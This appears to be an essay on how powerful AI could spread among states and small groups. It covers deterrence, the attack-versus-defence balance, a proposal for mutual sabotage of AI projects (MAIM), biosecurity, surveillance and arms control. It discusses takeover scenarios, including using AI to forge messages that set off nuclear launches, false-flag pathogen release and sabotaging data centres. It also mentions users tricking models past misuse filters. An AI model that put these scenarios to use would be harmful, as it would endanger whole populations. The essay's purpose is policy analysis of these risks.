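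Repeated play can also sustain cooperation without immediate retaliation. Suppose A attacks and gets a payoff of 5, but B then attacks in every later round, leaving A with 1 each time. If A waits instead, it gets 3 in every round. Waiting is better whenever the chance of another round is more than one half. But this works only if B survives and can identify the attacker. Herd's game has a single round because the winner leaves nobody able to punish it.

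Extra players make the stag hunt more fragile. Suppose retaliation survives, but one attack by anyone leaves everyone who waited with a payoff of 0. With nine players, each should wait only if each of the other eight has less than about a 13 per cent chance of attacking. With 100 players, the limit falls to about 1.1 per cent. So fear of someone else attacking can cause war among 100 actors even if each is far more trustworthy than peace among nine would require.

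An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes a similar argument about the decision to build AGI. It argues that the first country to have AGI would gain so much that the United States and China will each rush to launch an unsafe system before the other does. It predicts that both will accept even a high risk of extinction, because the winner would get all the benefits but bear only part of the harm.

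*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* disputes this with a calculation. Suppose winning the race is worth 1 and a disaster −9. If its rival is not building AGI, a country does worse on average by building it than by not building it once the chance of disaster is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent. Both countries would then prefer that neither built it, and an agreement could hold if each could check on the other. If a disaster is worth −1 instead, the threshold rises to 50 per cent.

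Governments may disagree about the risk, though, and one that estimates it at 2 per cent would still build under these payoffs. The more actors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will be this optimistic.

### Objections to Herd

One reader commented on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* that two of its premises seem to conflict. Herd argues that AGI will spread because its first owners will find it hard or dangerous to stop everyone else from building it, which would take a "pivotal act" such as sabotaging every rival project. But Herd also argues that whoever attacks first will probably win. If an attack is that effective, the first owner of an AGI could use one to stop the spread, and if it isn't, a later attacker should not expect to win either.

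Herd replied that an act can succeed and still be difficult and bloody, so a cautious AGI owner might put it off until a more ruthless one had the same power. Herd thought the worst person with an AGI was likely to attack first, because decent people don't begin by ordering their AI to build a secret army. But the objection did lead Herd to add a note two days after publication, saying that the first groups to control AGI would probably try to stop the spread, even at some risk. That makes a world of many AGIs less likely, though trying to prevent it could start a war.

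Another reader accepted that attackers have a large advantage in biology but doubted that they do elsewhere, since a lone attacker would face many defenders who also had AGI and far more resources. Herd answered that an attacker who stayed hidden could catch up, because factories that copy themselves grow exponentially. The reader replied that the defenders' factories can grow exponentially too. Herd then argued that most owners would be reluctant to turn the Earth or the Moon into a giant arms factory, so the most ruthless would grow fastest. Herd also thinks attackers have a physical advantage, since releasing a huge amount of energy is easier than building something that can withstand it, but concedes that the balance is unknown.

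Defenders may need to hold out in every field. The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* (2025) finds that the balance between attack and defence probably differs from field to field. It argues that strength in some fields may not protect defenders, because an attacker needs to win in only one, if that one is enough for a takeover. Good protection against hackers, for example, is little use against a plague. Defenders also have to obey the law, while an attacker can steal money and break into computers. But defenders can work openly with governments and the police, which an attacker cannot.

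The assumption that someone can hide is just as important. A reader of *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* noted that an early AGI would probably need either a large cluster of commercial chips, which is hard to run in secret, or its own chip factory, which is extremely hard to build. Herd agreed that this would delay the danger until robots could do most physical work, and guessed in 2024 that such robots would be available within ten years. Until then, an AGI's owner would have to prepare for world conquest with equipment that other people make and sell, and that they can count.

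Advice from AI might also prevent a war. Another reader argued that if attacking was likely to end in disaster and most owners would do better by cooperating, their AIs would tell them so. Herd was not sure that most owners would do better by cooperating. The argument also works best for owners with ordinary aims, because an owner who wanted to rule the world, or end it, could get good advice about how to do that. If the first attacker would win, an honest AI would have to tell its owner that too.

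A further objection is that nuclear weapons already favour the attacker, and the world has survived them. Herd argued that AGI could be different because it might let an attacker win without suffering retaliation, and because it might spread much further than nuclear weapons have.

Herd still thinks a handful of AGIs controlled by a few governments might coexist for a time. These owners could agree to share the enormous wealth that AGI might produce, which would reduce the temptation to attack, and could act together to stop anyone else from joining them. Herd doubts this would last indefinitely without some new way of coordinating, and sees little hope for it once teenagers and "other malcontents" have their own AGIs.

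So Herd has described a real danger without showing that it is the likely outcome. The conclusion depends on a weapon that destroys rivals' entire ability to retaliate, an owner who can prepare it unseen, and rivals who fail to act in time. Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons suggests that such a weapon will be very hard to get, at least against a major power. However, in the stag hunt, actors who fear each other enough may attack even if their targets could still retaliate.

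### Can more actors make attacks less likely?

More actors can mean more potential retaliators. If eight other states each have a 5 per cent chance of retaliating against an attacker, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one retaliates is about 34 per cent. With 99 other states, it is over 99 per cent. A contagious disease could give almost every government a motive to retaliate, because it would spread to countries that the attacker had no quarrel with.

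Real governments do not decide independently, though. Each would rather let another take the risk of retaliating, and knowing that many others could do it makes it easier to stay out. Smaller states may wait for a great power to move first, and all of these governments may hesitate if the attacker has nuclear weapons. The true chance of punishment could therefore be far below 99 per cent.

Each additional actor that can retaliate might also attack, blame the wrong country or have an accident. More actors therefore strengthen deterrence most when they can punish an attacker without having weapons of mass destruction, for example by cutting off trade or arresting the people responsible. Such punishment would matter much more to a government or a company than to a group that expected to die in its own attack.

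### Answering one weapon with another

A state can respond to a biological attack without using biological weapons. Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that a nuclear state can respond to any sufficiently serious threat by raising the risk of nuclear war. If AGI gave such states new ways to harm each other's people from a distance, it would only add to their existing ability to destroy each other's cities.

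The Gulf War gives mixed evidence on whether threats of this kind work. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush wrote to Saddam Hussein that Iraq would pay "a terrible price" if it used chemical or biological weapons, destroyed Kuwait's oil fields or supported terrorism against the coalition. Iraq did not use its chemical or biological weapons, possibly because of the threat, but its troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells despite it. James Baker, the US secretary of state, later wrote that Bush had already decided against retaliating with nuclear or chemical weapons.

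Sagan warned in a 2000 article that nuclear threats against chemical and biological attacks create a "commitment trap". If the threat fails to deter an attack, a president may feel forced to carry it out to protect the country's reputation, even though a conventional response would be wiser. New weapons would multiply such commitments. A government might, for example, promise a nuclear response to plagues, blackouts and drone attacks.

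A state with several kinds of weapon could be harder to disarm. Suppose an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying all of a rival's nuclear missiles, but only a 90 per cent chance of stopping its hidden drones and a 90 per cent chance of stopping its cyberweapons. If these chances are independent, the attacker has only about an 80 per cent chance of stopping all three. In the example of the province, the attacker needed about a 99 per cent chance of success. A second or third weapon could therefore protect a country whose nuclear forces had become vulnerable, if that weapon could do enough damage to deter the attacker.

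The same variety makes it harder to tell what would trigger a nuclear response. In November 2024 Russia revised its nuclear doctrine and added drones to the weapons whose mass launch across its border could justify such a response. The doctrine also covers attacks on sites that its nuclear forces need to retaliate. Seven months later, Ukraine's smuggled drones destroyed bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia responded with conventional missiles and drones. Its restraint was fortunate, but it also means that other countries cannot tell from the written doctrine what Russia would do, and the next attacker may rely too much on Russia holding back again.

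Weak states might respond to this confusion with a threat that nobody could misunderstand. A government that could not afford missile submarines might be able to make a highly contagious pathogen and threaten to release it if anyone invaded. It would not need a missile or even a target, because the disease would eventually reach the invader. In 1960, the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn discussed an extreme version of this idea, a "doomsday machine" that would automatically destroy all human life if an enemy attacked. He thought it would be frightening and possibly cheap, but rejected it because nobody could control it and one failure could kill everyone.

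A pathogen has the same flaw. If ten governments each kept one with a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of accidental release, the chance of at least one release in ten years would be nearly 10 per cent. Deterrence could not reduce that risk, because no one would have chosen to attack. A government's threat to release a pathogen would also be hard to believe, because the disease would kill its own people. The threat would be more believable if its leaders expected to lose everything anyway, but an invader might then have a reason to attack quickly, before those leaders were ready to use the pathogen.

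### Third parties who start other people's wars

A group too weak to destroy a country might still provoke two countries into fighting each other, which strategists call a catalytic war. In June 1914 a handful of young men, armed by Serbian officers, killed the heir to the Austrian throne and his wife, and the war that followed killed more than 15 million people. The 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan began after gunmen killed 26 people. In both cases the governments already distrusted each other, and the killers needed only simple weapons.

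A world of several weapons would offer more ways to do this on purpose. Instead of killing an official, a group could release a disease in one country and leave evidence that pointed to its rival, or break into a military network through the rival's computers. Herd lists faking messages to set off a series of nuclear launches as one way someone might use AI to seize power. The group would not need its own weapon of mass destruction, because it would be using somebody else's. The threat of retaliation would not deter it as long as the victim blamed the wrong country.

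Governments can protect themselves by waiting for better evidence, and they have more reason to wait if they know how easy evidence is to forge. The India–Pakistan fighting of 2025 began 15 days after the killings that prompted it, which left time to investigate and for other countries to step in. A government that feared losing its nuclear weapons to a surprise attack might think it had only minutes to act. Waiting also weakens deterrence, because an attacker who expects a long investigation has less reason to fear retaliation.

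## What could limit the danger where deterrence fails?

Threats of retaliation work badly against attackers nobody can identify, and hardly at all against people who expect to die. Governments and companies have four other ways to reduce the danger: slowing the spread of dangerous AI, threatening to sabotage rivals' AI projects, building defences, and agreeing on and enforcing common rules.

| Answer | Against states | Against small groups |
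|---|---|---|
| Slowing the spread | Buys time, but a major power can train its own models | Works well while the most dangerous models stay private |
| Sabotage | Could delay a rival, at the risk of war | Little use, since a downloaded model needs no large data centre |
| Defences | Useful against drones and hackers, poor against nuclear missiles | Useful even if nobody knows who the attackers are |
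| Joint governance | Treaties and shared standards | Close policing in every country |

### Slowing the spread

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose three controls to keep terrorists from getting AI that could help them build weapons. Governments would keep track of advanced AI chips, much as they account for enriched uranium, so that smugglers could not divert them. Companies would guard model weights as closely as state secrets. Developers would make their models refuse dangerous requests. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the United States and China could both support these controls, because neither wants terrorists to have biological weapons.

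Chip controls mainly affect people who want to train a model, so they do little to stop a group that downloads or steals one. In a 2024 RAND report, Sella Nevo and colleagues described five levels of security for model weights. The third level should stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. The fifth should stop the most determined operations of the most capable states, but no company could reach it quickly or without government help. A developer could therefore keep its weights from a group like Aum Shinrikyo long before it could keep them from China.

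Companies can also hold back a finished model. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. These filters check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Without good filters, a customer might trick a model into helping with a weapon, even if the company never releases the weights.

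Competitors can undo much of the benefit of such a pause. The best open-weight models are roughly four to eight months behind the leaders, so a group that cannot use Anthropic's newest model may soon have a similar one with no filters. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, made a broader objection in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She argued that a given capability gets cheaper every year, so governments would have to control more and more people and computers to keep it from spreading.

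Bostrom considers censorship a stopgap at best, since other people can rediscover whatever a government suppresses. He is more hopeful about controlling equipment in some fields. For example, governments could have researchers order DNA from a few closely monitored suppliers instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. They could also check the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories. These measures would still help after a dangerous AI model had spread, because someone following its instructions would still need the DNA. They would be weaker against someone who already worked in an approved laboratory, as the FBI believes the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters did. A single country with lax rules could also supply everyone else.

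### Threatening sabotage

For rival states, Hendrycks and colleagues propose a different approach called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that a state with the only superintelligence could dominate all the others, or lose control of it and endanger everyone, so rivals would see an attempt to build one as a threat to their survival. Those rivals could stop the attempt, because it would need huge data centres that are hard to hide and easy to damage. Since every government would expect to be stopped, none would seriously try to build superintelligence first.

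Suppose the United States has thousands of AI systems designing better ones without human help, and Chinese spies find out. China might first have an agent secretly spoil the training. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes a similar range of attacks, from hacking data centres to bombing the chips and energy supplies that training needs. Knowing that China could respond this way, Washington might prefer to negotiate.

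MAIM depends more on denial than on punishment, although its name echoes mutual assured destruction. A government has little reason to start a project that its rivals will wreck. It could protect the project by putting the data centre underground, but Hendrycks and colleagues think this would be slow and expensive, and rivals could attack before it was finished. They would rather keep data centres vulnerable, and they want governments to build them far from cities so that an attack would kill few people. They also want governments to tell each other which projects would provoke an attack.

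This advice is hard to combine with guarding model weights, because a data centre that is difficult to rob is usually difficult to sabotage too. Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues more generally that a country cannot maximise both its protection and the vulnerability that reassures its rivals. The third level of security on RAND's scale might serve both purposes, since it would keep out criminals but not a superpower's intelligence service. But a government that thought its survival depended on AI would be unlikely to stop at that level.

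Critics worry first about detection. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when China is only preparing a national cloud-computing service. An attack based on that mistake could start a war. Officials could also miss a real breakthrough. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025 because its developers had relied on better algorithms, which satellites cannot detect. Even a low error rate would be dangerous if governments acted on every alarm. If an intelligence agency watched 50 harmless projects and had a 2 per cent chance of misjudging each one in a given year, it would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm that year.

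It is also unclear what should trigger sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in many small steps, none of which seems worth a war. A defender of MAIM replied in a comment on their essay that fully automated AI research could be the red line, since rivals could detect it and it would probably take months to produce superintelligence. That is more specific than "too much progress" but may still be hard to apply. METR already credits AI with most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, and the human share of the work could keep shrinking with no obvious point at which the research became fully automated.

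*Refining MAIM*, by MIRI, an institute that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, finds that MAIM does not yet meet the usual conditions for deterrence, such as a clear red line and a believable threat. It also notes that any such plan assumes governments can spot dangerous progress and stop it in time. MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, called in 2023 for an international ban on frontier AI development, with member countries willing to bomb an illegal data centre. Governments under such a treaty would at least have agreed beforehand on what was forbidden, whereas MAIM is supposed to work even if they have agreed on very little.

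Escalation is probably the most serious problem. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so even an attack without missiles could be extremely risky for China. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose China counts nuclear war as a loss of 1,000 and American domination as a loss of 500, and sabotage has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the American project. If sabotage carries a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war, it makes sense only when China thinks domination is more than 40 per cent likely without it. If the risk of war is 30 per cent, sabotage doesn't make sense even when domination is otherwise certain.

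Better security could make MAIM more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI companies became very good at stopping hackers and spies, missile strikes might be the only way left to sabotage AI projects. They also doubt that sabotage could do more than delay AI, since algorithms and chips would keep improving until developers no longer needed huge data centres. A delay could still help if governments used it to prepare.

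AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* challenges critics to say what else a frightened state would do. It argues that Russia would not trust an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes, and that a lead of a few months, which looks harmless now, could become decisive once AI did all AI research. This is a good reason to expect sabotage, whether or not anyone recommends it, but a weaker reason to expect stability, since the sabotaged state could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

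### Building defences

Defences can work even if nobody finds the attacker or understands their motives. Speed matters most against a new disease. Laboratories can sequence the genetic material in sewage and look for unfamiliar microbes that are becoming more common. If infections double every three days, detecting an outbreak a month earlier means finding it at about 1,000 cases instead of a million.

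Detection helps only if people can act on it. In January 2020 the American company Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, but regulators did not authorise it until December. Clean air can protect people in the meantime, even from airborne germs that nobody has identified. Filters can remove germs from the air in buildings, and some ultraviolet lamps kill them with light that barely penetrates skin. If each infected person would normally infect three others, an outbreak shrinks once such measures prevent more than two-thirds of infections. For a disease as contagious as measles, where one person may infect fifteen others, the measures would have to prevent about 93 per cent.

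Air-cleaning systems would have to be in place before a biological attack, in homes and buses as well as offices, and they would not stop diseases that spread through food, insects or touch. They would also cost money every year, even if no attack came. But they would reduce colds, influenza and natural epidemics too, so governments could justify some of the expense without knowing how likely an attack is.

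In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that as both sides put more effort into attacking and defending software, the attacker will benefit first and the defender later. They find the same pattern in ground invasions. A small army cannot cover its whole front, so as both armies grow, the attacker can send more troops through the gaps until the defender has enough troops to close them.

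More powerful AI could make software much less safe before making it much safer. Consider a simple model in which a program has ten serious flaws. Attacker and defender search separately, each with the same chance of finding any given flaw, and the attacker gets in by finding one that the defender has missed. If better AI raises that chance from 10 to 50 per cent for both sides, the attacker's success rate rises from 61 to 94 per cent. If the chance reaches 99 per cent, the success rate falls below 10 per cent.

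The calculation assumes that defenders repair every flaw they find, which they often do not. Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry malware used that flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers whose owners had not installed the fix, including many in British hospitals. Companies are also adding new weaknesses. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, argue that AI is becoming essential to America's critical infrastructure faster than anyone can protect against the risks. Keeping manual controls and people who know how to use them helped in Ukraine in 2015, and would help even if software defences failed.

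Defence against drones depends heavily on cost. A missile that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars is a poor way to stop a drone that costs a few thousand, so Ukraine has built small interceptor drones for a few thousand dollars each that can chase and ram larger Russian ones. AI could help such interceptors find their targets, but it could also guide the attacking drones, and attackers can choose where to strike. Protecting everyone in a large city from thousands of tiny drones would be much harder than protecting an air base, which an army can surround with sensors and interceptors.

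### Time to adapt

As an alternative to non-proliferation, Toner proposes making good use of "adaptation buffers", the time that usually passes between a company first developing a dangerous capability and that capability becoming cheap and widely available. Governments and companies can use this time to study the capability and prepare for it. For example, makers of industrial software could use a leading model to repair flaws before attackers had a similar one.

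The present lag of four to eight months may be long enough for a well-run software company. It is too short to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine at the speed of 2020, let alone change the ventilation in millions of buildings. Defenders would have to start before the capability appeared, or developers would have to lengthen the lag by publishing later. A temporary limit on the spread of AI can therefore be useful even if a permanent one is impossible. For technology in general, Bostrom similarly recommends slowing down the most dangerous inventions and speeding up protective ones, so that as far as possible the protection arrives first.

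Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will change more slowly and so set the pace of its effects. They therefore want to reform institutions to cope better. Their argument is strong for dangers that spread through the economy, where there may be years to adjust.

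However, slow institutions hold back some people more than others. A hospital or a water company may need years to replace old equipment and retrain its staff, while five people planning an attack have hardly any institution to reform. If Kapoor and colleagues are right about the pace of change, defenders could be slow to adopt AI for the same reasons as most other users. Resilience is still worth paying for, but the work would have to begin well before the attackers were ready.

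### Policing individuals

If one release of a weapon can kill billions, a single failure of defences may be enough to cause those deaths. Bostrom thinks only extremely effective preventive policing could reliably protect a world in which individuals had such weapons. The police would have to notice anyone who began preparing an attack and stop them in time.

Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to computers. AI would examine the recordings and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who could question the wearer or send the police. At about $140 per person per year, monitoring 8 billion people would cost roughly $1.1 trillion annually. Bostrom puts the cost at less than 1 per cent of world output and thinks savings from lower crime might cover it.

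Accuracy may be a bigger problem than cost. If one person in a million would attempt an attack, the police would have to find 8,000 people worldwide. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping all of them, the police could have no more than about a one in 76,000 chance of missing each one. If they also wrongly identified one innocent person in 10,000 as a plotter, they would accuse 800,000 people, or a hundred for every real plotter. Bostrom expects that the public might accept locking up that many innocent people after the loss of a few great cities, but they are much less likely to accept it before any attack.

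Partial surveillance could still be worthwhile. If an attack requires certain materials or a particular kind of laboratory, the police can watch those and leave most people alone. This helps less the fewer steps an attack takes and the more those steps look like ordinary life.

### Agreements between states

Domestic surveillance would do little to restrain governments themselves, and Bostrom thinks it could make war worse by giving them more control over their populations. For a weapon that tempts states to strike first, he proposes global governance strong enough to forbid its use. A world authority could order every state to disarm and send its own inspectors to check, or it could keep some weapons to deal with states that cheat.

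The nuclear record on disarmament is discouraging. Throughout the Cold War, both superpowers knew they might destroy each other, yet decades of negotiation produced only limited cuts in their arsenals. Bostrom notes that a more dangerous weapon might make states more willing to agree to disarm, but it might also give them stronger reasons to refuse. Such agreements can take decades, while a new danger might become urgent within a few years.

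Vaynman and Volpe, also in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, propose something much less ambitious. They say AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look alike and are both widespread. Inspectors at a nuclear power station learn little about a country's army, but inspectors who examined its AI models, training data and software might learn military and commercial secrets. Most governments would therefore rather accept an arms race than allow such inspections.

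One proposal is to make military AI easy to recognise instead of trying to limit AI itself. Armed forces could put a cryptographic mark in their AI systems, run them on special chips, or keep them on separate networks. There is a precedent in rocketry. In the early 1960s, long-range missiles and space rockets looked much the same and stood on similar launch sites. They became easy to tell apart by the 1970s, when armies had put their missiles in underground silos while space agencies kept using large rockets above ground.

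A cartel of the leading states and AI companies would set these standards. Members would inspect each other's military systems and refuse to share military AI with countries that ignored the rules. Vaynman and Volpe argue that companies would join for commercial reasons, as they have joined similar schemes before. American chemical firms, for instance, stood to lose up to $600 million a year if shut out of markets regulated by the Chemical Weapons Convention. AI companies might likewise fear losing government contracts.

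Vaynman and Volpe concede that a cartel could not survive if cheating brought a large and lasting advantage. It would work if the leading countries stayed nearly level and none expected to win by a sudden breakthrough, but states also have the least reason to fear one another under those conditions. Marking military systems also would not stop a terrorist who used a civilian model. The cartel's members could separately agree not to publish models with dangerous capabilities, which would do more than marking to limit the danger from small groups.

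Any such agreement needs inspection that both sides trust. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over how many on-site inspections to allow each year under a ban on all nuclear tests. The United States wanted seven and the Soviet Union offered three, and they settled for the partial ban instead.

AI would be harder to inspect than nuclear weapons, which inspectors can check with physical measurements. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe how inspectors measured the neutrons from Soviet missiles' warheads to tell a banned type of missile from a legal one that looked identical. Nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI system will behave dangerously.

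*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes building some of the checks into AI chips. A state could then assure its rivals that its AI work would not upset the balance of power or undermine their nuclear deterrents. The chips might well be able to show how much computing a project had used. It is much less clear how to recognise research on finding submarines, because it may involve the same calculations as research on whales or earthquakes.

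### The danger of too few holders

Apart from defences, most of these answers would concentrate power over AI. Limits on publication favour the companies and countries that are already ahead. Wildeford and Delaney observe that MAIM would lock in the present balance of power. Worldwide surveillance would give whoever controlled it more power over ordinary people than any past dictator had.

Tyranny might also become harder to overthrow. Tom Davidson and colleagues argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and that AI could replace many of them. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament, whereas loyal military robots would have done so. Bostrom writes that a world government would be a "single point of failure". If a bad leader or ideology captured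 it, no other country would be left to resist or to show that people could live differently.

The two dangers grow at different rates, though. Suppose 100 million people could each make a weapon of mass destruction, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of using it in a given year. The chance of at least one attack would be nearly 10 per cent a year. If only ten people could make one, the chance would fall to one in 100 million. Reducing the number from ten to one would remove almost none of the original danger from individuals, but it would remove nine people who might have resisted the last one.

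The main argument for a single holder is therefore the risk of war among the ten holders. That risk could be serious if AI favoured a surprise attack, but a single holder would have to be trustworthy for as long as its control lasted. An agreement among several governments and companies would keep some protection against both war and abuse by a single holder, provided that the members could monitor each other and that courts, legislatures and outside researchers could monitor them all.

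Narrow restrictions also concentrate less power than broad ones. A company that blocks help with dangerous virology but sells its model to everyone for other uses keeps most of the benefits of wide access, while a government that keeps all advanced AI for itself gains an advantage over its own citizens as well as its enemies. Restricting only a few dangerous skills, and giving vetted researchers access to them, would therefore be much safer politically than a monopoly, but harder to enforce against anyone who had the model's weights.
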